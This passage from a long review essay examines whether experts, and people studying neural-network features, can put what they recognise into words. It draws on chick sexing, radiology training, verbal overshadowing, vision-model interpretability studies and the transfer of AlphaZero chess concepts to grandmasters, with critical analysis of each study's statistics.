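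Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing then sorted the 18 photographs, knowing that half were of males. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading one page of instructions on how to find the bump. The page described a male's bump as round and full "like a ball or watermelon", and a female's as pointed or flat. Everyone sorted the photographs again in a different order, without being told which of their first answers were right. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years of full-time work, also judged the photographs.

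| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two random halves of the professional group. This suggests that the professionals were also relying on the shape of the bump. Some of them already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Part of the missing information was where to look, and none of the five professionals could remember seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live chicks and having an expert check their answers.

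The experiment doesn't show that a page of text can replace the skill. Biederman and Shiffrar developed their rule from the same 18 photographs they used for the test, so they didn't measure how well it works on new chicks. The page also included drawn examples of each sex, so readers had more than a verbal description. And the comparison was unfair to the professionals, who had never worked from photographs. With a live chick, they can vary the pressure on the bump and watch its shape change. The photographs also came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Weighting them by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' score to 89.8%.

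A score of about 90% would also be far too low for a hatchery. One employer in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they lost money unless they were right at least 97.2% of the time. A novice with 89.8% accuracy would have owed almost $27 for every thousand chicks. The professionals estimated that they needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy but an average of 3.3 years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn very rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers recognise these types by comparing them with earlier examples, since the shape of the bump is unclear. They also doubt that their novices could handle live chicks well enough to match professionals. The description therefore covers the most common cases, and the last few percentage points of accuracy may still depend on examples.

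Biederman and Shiffrar give a reason why this rule was so easy to use. A convex outline looks convex from almost any angle, and people are much better at seeing whether a line is curved than at judging how curved it is. Their other example is a drawing of seven NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks, which a reader can sort into the two groups after learning that only Warsaw Pact turrets have a completely rounded rear. Descriptions may work less well when the relevant property is a matter of degree.

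Horsey argues more generally that experts may be using separate cues even when they seem to recognise a whole at once. Fluent readers feel that they take in whole words, but when asked whether "rows" is a flower, they often say yes, which suggests that they have converted the letters into sounds. Birdwatchers have a word, "jizz", for the overall look that lets them identify a distant bird. A large crowd once gathered to see a wading bird with an unfamiliar jizz, which turned out, when it came closer, to be a common species that had lost its tail.

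### How interviewers draw out expert knowledge

Biederman and Shiffrar had an expert point to what mattered, then described it themselves. Researchers who study experts at work divide the task in the same way when they use the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed. An interviewer asks for one difficult case that the expert handled personally, because questions about a particular event are easier to answer than "How do you do it?" Together they build a timeline and go back over each moment when the expert's view of the situation changed. The interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what else it could have meant, and what a beginner would have missed.

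Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with nurses who cared for premature and seriously ill newborns. Some of these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests confirmed it, but at first they could not explain how. The interviewers asked about specific babies and used the answers to assemble a list of signs, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses from another hospital and led to a training programme for new staff.

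Much of the nurses' knowledge was therefore relational in Collins's sense, meaning that they could state it once someone asked in the right way. But the list doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from the signs on it. To find out, researchers would have to give the list to people without the nurses' experience and compare their judgments of new babies with the nurses' judgments.

*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Richard Clark and colleagues, 2012) estimated how much experts leave out when they explain a procedure without help. Trauma surgeons explained how to insert a temporary tube that restores blood flow through a damaged artery in the thigh. Their explanations omitted about 70% of the decisions that a surgeon has to make, compared with a fuller account based on structured interviews with other surgeons.

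That figure suggests that experts can put into words knowledge they had left out, though it is sometimes used to show how little of their knowledge words can capture. An omission counts only if the fuller account includes the missing decision, so surgeons had put every decision counted as omitted into words. The estimate does not cover knowledge that the interviews also missed.

### When to trust a judgment that nobody can explain

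People sometimes have to decide whether to rely on an expert's judgment before anyone has put the reasons for it into words. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied successful experts such as firefighters, tried to resolve their differences on this question. They agreed that, for an expert's intuition to be reliable, the situation must contain stable cues that indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is not good evidence that an intuition is right.

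Chick sexers easily meet both conditions, since the sexes differ physically and hatcheries check the results. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts usually don't, however experienced they are. Radiologists are somewhere in between. The images contain signs of disease, but feedback on them is often late or missing, as Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*. Training with images whose diagnosis is already known can provide that feedback.

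Radiologists often report a feeling that something is wrong with an image before they can say what or where. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) describes evidence that this feeling can be accurate. After seeing a mammogram for half a second or less, radiologists can tell normal from abnormal breasts better than chance. They can do this to some extent even when the image shows the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or a breast that won't develop visible cancer until years later.

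The researchers tested whether people without medical training could learn this sign from examples by showing 15 of them about 6,470 mammograms over nine sessions. Participants rated how sure they were that each image was normal or abnormal, then learned whether they were right. Nobody told them what to look for or where any abnormality was. Some of the abnormal images contained visible lesions, and others had only the global sign. Participants also took a test without feedback on 200 other images before training, right after it, and at least a week later.

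Across all 15 people, average *d*′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.26, equivalent to about 58%, 61% and 57% correct in a forced-choice test. The differences between the three tests were not statistically significant. The researchers then separately analysed nine "learners", whose scores had tended to rise during training. Their *d*′ on the tests rose by a statistically significant 0.21, but most of that gain had gone by the final test. After training, their *d*′ for images without visible lesions was 0.57, close to the 0.59 that radiologists had achieved in an earlier experiment with images of healthy breasts opposite a cancerous one.

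Reporting improvement only among the people who improved could exaggerate the effect. Raat and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who answered at random, and found no comparable gain among the simulated learners. But the real learners may have differed from the other participants in motivation or initial ability, and they could already detect the global sign better than chance before training. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that some people can use the sign, but weaker evidence that feedback taught them to use it.

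Raat and colleagues interpret the rapid forgetting as support for perceptual learning, because people would probably have remembered an explicit strategy. They also say radiologists' ability to detect the sign depends on how many cases they read in a year, not on their years of experience. Still, a small gain that disappears within about a week could have other causes, such as a temporary change in how participants approached the task.

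The experiment also does not establish that the sign cannot be described, because it tested whether people could detect the sign, not whether they could explain it. In earlier work, blurring mammograms greatly reduced radiologists' ability to detect the sign, while keeping only the fine detail preserved most of that ability. This suggests that the sign is something in the fine texture of the whole breast. That description is too vague to teach a beginner well, but it narrows the search for a better one.

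### Does a description help people who are already learning from examples?

Other medical images are easier to learn from. In *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) trained students with no medical background to say whether an X-ray showed a broken hip. After a mistake, the students saw the image again, with arrows marking any fracture, but received no rules for recognising one. Two groups averaged 55.9% on a test before training.

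The researchers estimated that the five best students in a group would match the accuracy of qualified radiologists after about 1,121 images, or 52 minutes of training. They calculated this by interpolating linearly between groups that had seen different numbers of images. They picked the best students from the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, which reduces the role of luck. The average student did not catch up even after 1,280 presentations, although the gap was small. Marris and colleagues report an average of about 90% after two sessions, compared with 94% for experts. Detecting one kind of fracture in one kind of image is also only a small part of a radiologist's job.

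Chen and colleagues found that students who trained only on difficult images did worse than students who had seen fewer images of mixed difficulty. The researchers attribute this to the difficult images being unrepresentative of those in the test. They also found that showing 320 images twice worked as well as showing 640 different ones.

The hip experiment left open whether a verbal description would have helped. Marris and colleagues tested this with ultrasound images of the liver, which beginners graded for fat on a scale from 1 to 7. The correct grade was the average rating of five experts. In the first experiment, 90 people practised on 100 images in each of four sessions and saw the correct grade after every answer. They improved, mainly in the first session, but stayed well behind the experts. Another 71 people practised by comparing two livers at a time and improved less, perhaps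 because the test still required them to grade one liver.

The researchers then asked the experts which features they looked at. The experts named the brightness of the background tissue, the brightness of the white lines around blood vessels, and the difference in brightness between the upper and lower parts of the liver. In the next experiment, 200 new participants received a brief introduction with one labelled image and four examples, then practised on 90 images. About half saw only the right grade after each answer. The others also saw circles, arrows and short descriptions pointing out the three features.

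The added descriptions made no detectable difference. Introducing the three features one at a time did not help either. After training, participants were wrong by an average of 1.45 grades, compared with 0.75 for the experts.

When the researchers questioned the experts further, they found that the three features were only part of the explanation. For example, an expert might first notice from the blood vessels that the operator had set the ultrasound machine's amplification too high, and then interpret the brightness of everything else differently. The list of features left out this reasoning about how the machine produces an image. Experts can state at least some of it, but a beginner would need a lot of background knowledge to follow it. Marris and colleagues also allow that experts may rely on things they can't articulate, and that 90 images were not enough practice.

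The contrast with the chicks suggests that a short description is likely to succeed when the judgment is simple. People following the chick instructions had to look in one place and tell two shapes apart. With the liver descriptions, they had to judge several shades of grey, and the meaning of each shade depended on the rest of the image. If recognizing a network feature is like the liver task, an accurate description of it could still fail to help anyone who lacks practice or background knowledge.

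### Describing something can make it harder to recognise

Putting an experience into words can even make people worse at recognizing what they saw. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, showed people a video of a bank robbery. Later, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick out the robber from eight photographs. Of those who had described the face, 38% chose correctly, compared with 64% of the others.

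Many researchers had trouble repeating this result, so a large group of laboratories ran the same procedure in a project that Victoria Alogna and colleagues reported in 2014. They confirmed the effect, but it was smaller than it first appeared and depended on timing. Describing the face lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points across 22 laboratories when participants wrote their description 20 minutes after the video and saw the photographs immediately afterwards. It lowered accuracy by only about 4 points across 31 laboratories when they wrote it straight after the video and saw the photographs 20 minutes later.

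Psychologists have several explanations. People may remember their own inaccurate description instead of the face, or describing separate features may lead them to stop judging the face as a whole. They may also become more cautious and say more often that the robber isn't there. The replications can't rule this out, because the robber's photograph was always among the eight. If caution is the reason, describing the face made people less willing to choose a photograph without changing what they knew about the face.

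People in these experiments did not learn a category from many examples, so the size of the effect may not carry over to network features. Still, a researcher who asks people to describe a feature just before testing whether they can recognise it may underestimate what they have learned. Testing recognition first, or using different people for each task, avoids this problem.

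## Can people predict what a vision network's features respond to, and can they describe it?

People who have seen a feature's exemplars can usually pick out a new photograph that activates it strongly, at least when the alternative hardly activates it. Researchers have measured this since 2020, but they have rarely measured whether people can also describe the feature. In the main study that tested this, from 2026, a computer scored the descriptions, and no other people were asked to use them.

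### Choosing between two photographs

The forced-choice test began as a check on feature visualizations. These are synthetic images that a computer makes by repeatedly adjusting pixels to strengthen the response of one unit in a network. Many researchers used them to explain networks, but nobody had measured how well they help people predict a unit's response to ordinary photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues measured this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

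Each trial had the same layout as the corn example, with nine images that activated the unit strongly, nine that activated it weakly, and two new photographs. Depending on the condition, the 18 images were either all photographs or all synthetic. The two new photographs came from opposite ends of a ranking of ImageNet photographs by how strongly they activated the unit. Participants clicked on the one they expected to activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer.

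Ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthetic images. With no references they were close to 50%, so they could tell little from the two candidates alone. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on such networks did no better than the others. In one condition of that experiment, people saw a single strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones for contrast. They still chose correctly 73% of the time, which is good evidence that they learned something from that photograph.

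Participants did not have to describe any unit, but a few remarks suggest that people could sometimes choose the correct image without being able to explain why. Four participants said that their first "gut feeling" about the synthetic images was more reliable. Borowski and colleagues looked through the difficult units themselves and were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image". Three participants also said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

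In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the same test on nine networks, with 767 units and more than 1,900 online participants. The largest network had 13 times as many adjustable numbers as GoogLeNet, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

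That 80% depends on very easy candidates. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with the same reference images but less extreme candidate photographs. Accuracy fell sharply even when the candidates came from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. Units that people had found easy in the original test often became hard. Activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak, which suggests that the milder photographs did not belong to a separate concept. People had apparently learned what the images that activate a unit most strongly look like, but not much about how the unit responds to more ordinary ones.

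### How much of the success came from elimination?

In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, people who saw uninformative examples still scored above 50%, presumably by elimination. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, an older type of network, and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a newer type that divides an image into patches. People can therefore score higher without informative examples on some networks than on others.

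In the original experiment, people had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 and 26 points, so Colin and colleagues concluded that the ranking reverses. But subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. Suppose that people recognise the feature on a share *k* of trials, and on the others fall back on elimination and score the baseline *b*. Their total score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, so

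*k* = (score − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal, so the control experiment doesn't show which network is easier to understand. But with either correction, most of the success above chance came from the exemplars and not from elimination.

### Pointing and writing

For their main study, Colin and colleagues dropped the two candidates and the weakly activating panel. They compared six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to particular tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

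The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the activity in each network's final layer into features. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and selected the three features that contributed most to the network's classification of it. Removing repeats left between 545 and 1,305 features per network. This method limits the study to features that matter for classification, but it may also favour features that are easy to name, because the networks were sorting photographs into categories that already have names.

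Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, a heatmap for each showing where the feature responded, and one synthetic image. In the pointing task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the writing task, they described the feature in one short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers roughly 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the attention checks.

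The pointing task measures localizability. A computer produced a heatmap of the new photograph and looked up the value where the person had clicked. Let *p* be the share of the image with a lower value than the clicked spot, and *m* the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is less than *m*, and

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

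A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. Suppose a feature responds in one small area, so that 80% of the image has below-average activation. A click on a spot with higher activation than 90% of the image then scores 0.75, and a click on a spot with higher activation than 60% scores 0.375.

Random clicking would not usually produce a score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level. Random clicks score 0.75 − *m*/2 on average, which is only 0.35 in this example, so the scale is stricter for features with a small active area. But people don't click at random, and someone who always clicked on the main object might do well on many features without having learned anything about them. The formula does not correct for that.

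The writing task measures semanticity, which has two parts, plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, the researchers cropped each of the nine photographs to its most active area and compared the crops with the description using CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors. The score is the average cosine similarity between the crops' vectors and the description's, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with images of the wrong feature averaged 0.19. To measure agreement, they had a language model compare different people's descriptions of the same feature. This part of the study covered about 300 features per network, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest to locate.

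| Network | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled photographs, on all three measures. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to a person. Alternatively, the autoencoders may have failed to separate some concepts, and people struggled because they were looking at a mixture. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each network from a different random start, only about half of the features from CLIP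 and DINOv3 had a close match in the new set, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the unmatched features changed the localizability scores by at most about three points, so they don't explain the ranking. A feature could still be a mixture even if it appears every time.

People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did. DINOv2, the network they felt most confident about, came last on localizability and agreement, and second to last on plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). If an overseer asks people whether features make sense to them, they could therefore say yes about the ones they understand least.

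### Why six averages cannot count features

Networks whose features were easy to locate also tended to have features that people described well. Across the six networks, localizability had a correlation of 0.84 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tasks measure the same stable property, and suggest that either task may be enough in future work. If that were true of individual features, there would be few that people can learn but not describe.

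Six networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.09 to 0.98. The study also draws different conclusions from two correlations of similar size, and neither conclusion is secure with so few networks. It describes a correlation of 0.80 between plausibility and agreement as strong, although the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). But it reports no relationship between plausibility and how well a network divides a scene into objects, where the correlation was −0.77 (*p* = 0.072).

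Including more networks would make the estimated correlation more precise, but it would still be a correlation across networks, not across individual features. In the following invented example, three networks have 100 features each, and the number of features that are easy to locate correlates perfectly with the number that are easy to describe.

| Network | Easy to locate | Easy to describe | Easy to locate but hard to describe |
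|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0 to 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 to 40 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0 to 20 |

The correlation between the two middle columns is 1. But in network A, the 40 features that are easy to locate could be the same ones that are easy to describe, or 40 different ones. The totals would be the same in both cases, so they don't show whether network A has no features of the kind in the last column or 40.

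A pattern that holds across networks may also fail to hold among the units within them. Colin and colleagues found that networks whose features respond in small areas were much easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.91 between localizability and interpretability. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated an individual unit's response was and how well people predicted it. The two studies used different tests and different kinds of unit, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

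Colin and colleagues show examples of features that people located well but described badly, along with examples of the other three combinations. They don't say how many there are, and their data would give only a rough count because they tested many features briefly instead of a few thoroughly. Each network had 1,677 pointing trials, or between one and three clicks for an average feature. With so few answers, a lucky click would make a hard feature look easy to locate, and a careless sentence would make an easy feature look hard to describe. Some features would therefore seem learnable but not describable even if none were.

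### Can CLIP recognise a good description of an unusual feature?

A feature can also seem hard to describe because the scoring program gives a good description a low score. CLIP learned to match photographs with their captions, and people who write captions mostly name the things in the picture and seldom mention textures or patterns. This is why the captioning program that Laina and colleagues used missed the felt and black-circle clusters. A participant might correctly write "the place where a curved edge meets a plain background", yet CLIP could still score that description below a wrong guess that names an object.

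Object names can strongly affect how CLIP scores a description. Colin and colleagues compared two descriptions of one feature, "stingray" and the better-fitting "stingray's bulging eyes". Both scored 0.312 when CLIP was given whole photographs. When it was given only crops around the most active area, the better description scored 0.290 and "stingray" scored 0.261, which is why the researchers used crops. Cropping helps when a feature responds to part of a nameable object, but probably helps less when it responds to a texture or spatial arrangement that captions seldom have words for.

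The researchers also rescored every description with six other programs. The new scores for individual descriptions had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the original ones, and ViT-B always scored higher than the four foundation models. But all six programs had also learned from images paired with text, so they could share the same blind spot. CLIP may also give descriptions of its own features higher scores than other programs would. People's descriptions of CLIP features ranked third among the six networks when CLIP scored them, but fifth when a program called BLIP did.

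Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside scorer has biases, but argue that using the same scorer throughout keeps the comparison between networks fair. That holds only if features that captions leave out are equally common in all the networks. If DINOv2, which learned without any text, has more of these features than ViT-B, the scorer's bias would lower its scores more. Even a fair ranking of the networks would not show how many features people described well enough for someone else to use.

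Human judges can also accept descriptions that are too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that researchers usually check a description by showing raters the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking how well the description matches them. This tests whether the description covers those inputs, but not whether it also covers many inputs that leave the neuron inactive. For example, "animal" fits every image that strongly activates a feature for dogs' ears, but it would be little help in predicting the feature's response to a photograph of a horse.

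### The missing test

Researchers could test the descriptions without CLIP by giving the sentences from the writing task to new participants who have never seen the exemplars, and asking them to click on the same new photographs as before. A second group would see the exemplars but no description. A third would see neither, which would show how well people do by clicking on the main object. For each feature, the difference between the first two groups' scores would measure how much its descriptions leave out.

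Nobody appears to have published this comparison for individual features of any network. Laina and colleagues came closest, but they tested clusters of photographs, which a single feature may not resemble. They also reported results for the harder version of their test, with very similar alternatives, only for people who saw examples. A loose description would be most likely to fail in that version.

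*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested both abilities in the same people, in a small experiment on features from a sparse autoencoder. The 21 initial participants looked at five exemplars of a feature, wrote down what it responded to, and then predicted its activation on new images. The experiment used only two features, bare tree branches and bodies of water, which are both easy to name. The researchers also removed participants whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. That makes sense for checking whether the descriptions were reasonable, but it would also have removed anyone who could predict the features without being able to describe them.

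Two studies of language models have each run half of the test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, ran the half that uses examples, with themselves as the participants. In each trial, they looked at five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and tried to find the one that didn't. They tested 56 features from a small language model and averaged 65% correct, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

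Paulo and Belrose also compared these results with scores for written descriptions of the same features, which a language model had used to predict activations. The correlation was 0.69 when the model judged whether a highlighted word activated the feature, and 0.50 when it judged whole passages. Unlike the figures for the six vision networks, these correlations compare individual features. Because they are imperfect, there could be some features that people can learn but the descriptions fail to convey. But a poor description, a poor reader or the small number of trials per feature would also lower the correlation, so the features alone can't be assumed to explain it. Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can describe it briefly.

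*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could use a description of a feature to predict what activates it. Three people read each description and chose which of two texts activated the feature. The other text was similar in meaning but did not activate the feature at all. Each person judged 50 features, and the study compared descriptions from five sources.

| Source of the description | Average correct out of 50 | Accuracy |
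|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default labels | 31.00 | 62% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 63% |
| Neuronpedia, labels by GPT-5 | 37.33 | 75% |
| Neuronpedia, labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 81% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% |

Neuronpedia is a public website where researchers look up features and their labels. Readers using its default labels scored only 12 points above guessing. They scored 37 points above guessing with descriptions from SAEExplainer, a model that learned to write them by checking whether new texts based on them activated the feature. Much of the problem was therefore the labels, but someone who had tested only the default ones could easily have concluded that many of these features are hard to put into words.

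We can't tell from these results how much the best descriptions leave out, because nobody did the same task after seeing exemplars. If such a group had scored 90%, the SAEExplainer descriptions would convey 93% of what people learn from exemplars, but if it had scored 100%, they would convey 75%. We can't use the results from Paulo and Belrose to estimate that group's score, since they come from a different model and a task with a different chance level.

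The full test would not be especially expensive. To reliably detect a drop from 80% with exemplars to 60% with a description for a single feature, researchers would need about 80 answers from each group. Testing 300 features with three groups would take 72,000 answers, fewer than the 130,000 that Zimmermann and colleagues collected. It would cost around $9,000 at the rate they estimated in 2023, about 12.5 cents per answer. Seven or eight of the 300 features would show a significant advantage for exemplars by chance, so researchers would need to find clearly more than that as evidence of a real gap. They would also need to try several descriptions of each feature and test the best one on new participants.

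## Have people learned new concepts from a network, and could they say what they had learned?

People have probably learned new concepts from neural networks, but the evidence is limited, and they could put only part of what they learned into words. In the best-known case, chess grandmasters learned from examples alone. Eye doctors learned from both words and examples to tell men's eyes from women's. In a study of court decisions, people looked at examples to work out how to describe the concept in words.

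### Looking for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack

DeepMind's AI program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that researchers could still find many familiar human concepts in its network's activity. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't already have. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

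AlphaZero's network looks at a position and estimates which side is winning and which moves are promising. A search program then uses these estimates to play out many continuations and choose between them. Schut and colleagues reasoned that if the search prefers one continuation to another, some concept may explain why. They represented a concept as a vector *v* in the activity of one layer. If **z**⁺ₜ is the activity after *t* moves of the preferred continuation and **z**⁻ₜ the activity after *t* moves of a rejected one, the task is to

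minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, subject to *v* · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · **z**⁻ₜ for every *t*.

The product *v* · **z** measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, so the inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as in the alternative. Minimising the sum pushes most of the numbers in *v* to zero, which limits the concept to a few neurons. The problem is convex, so a solution that cannot be improved by any small change is the best one overall. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

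In an invented example with three neurons, activity in the preferred line exceeds activity in the rejected line by (3, 1, −2) after one move and by (2, −1, 1) after two. If *v* must separate the lines by at least 1 each time, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is *v* = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first neuron. Without some minimum gap, a vector of zeros would satisfy every inequality.

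Many vectors fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers added more rejected lines that branched off at later moves. They also used only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it disagreed about the best move, hoping to find knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training.

Most of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. First, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

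The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In the layer they studied most, AlphaZero's games produced activity in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The positions themselves were about equally varied, so the extra directions seemed to reflect something about how AlphaZero plays. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from each set:

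novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games).

They kept a concept only if this number was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. About 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

A positive novelty score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. Players may still understand the concept, even if it seldom comes up in their own games. The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so we can't use the experiment to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

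### Eleven more puzzles

Four of the world's top grandmasters took part. In the first phase, each looked for the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. AlphaZero's choice counted as correct. In the second, they studied the same positions alongside the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together.

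The preprint reports only percentages, but the 2025 version gives the number of puzzles behind them.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The 2025 version lists the fourth grandmaster's final-phase score as 7 of 15, or 47%, but still reports an improvement of 6 points, which fits 7 of 16. Either way, the smallest gain is one puzzle. More than 40% of the time, a player with a constant 40% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least one more in a second set of 16 than in the first, without learning anything.

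Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But that error seems too small for the published counts. Spreading the gains as evenly as the counts allow gives a standard error of about 0.32. The improvement would still be statistically significant, but a less even spread could bring it close to the usual threshold.

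A larger problem is that the study had no control group. The final puzzles may have been easier, since the researchers divided a small number of puzzles between the phases at random. The players may also have learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the natural move and look for a quiet one. In the 2025 version, the researchers accept that this kind of priming could explain part of the improvement, but argue that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious and so had less to gain from such a hint than weaker players.

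That is plausible, but the experiment with the AI student gives some reason for doubt. Training on one concept's positions also made the student better at random positions, although by less, according to the preprint. If studying a concept teaches a network some general chess, it could do the same for a person. The researchers could have checked this by giving the same four players some final puzzles from concepts they had not studied. A bigger improvement on the studied concepts would be hard to explain as general improvement at chess.

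The scores could also understate what the players learned. According to the preprint, in the final phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another, which the researchers counted as wrong. Some players may have recognised the idea without trusting it enough to play it.

Schut and colleagues describe the 2025 results as a proof of concept and call for a larger study, but no one appears to have repeated the test with grandmasters. Outsiders can't repeat it exactly, because AlphaZero's code is not public and the researchers have not released each player's answers. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts to Leela Chess Zero, a public program modelled on AlphaZero that outsiders could use to repeat the test.

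It is also unclear how widely the concepts apply. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. The network that paper studied plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but falls to near amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. AlphaZero is a different program, but this drop is a reason to check whether its concepts also depend on familiar positions.

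### Explaining a move without explaining the concept

The grandmasters had little trouble explaining individual moves after seeing AlphaZero's calculations. In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

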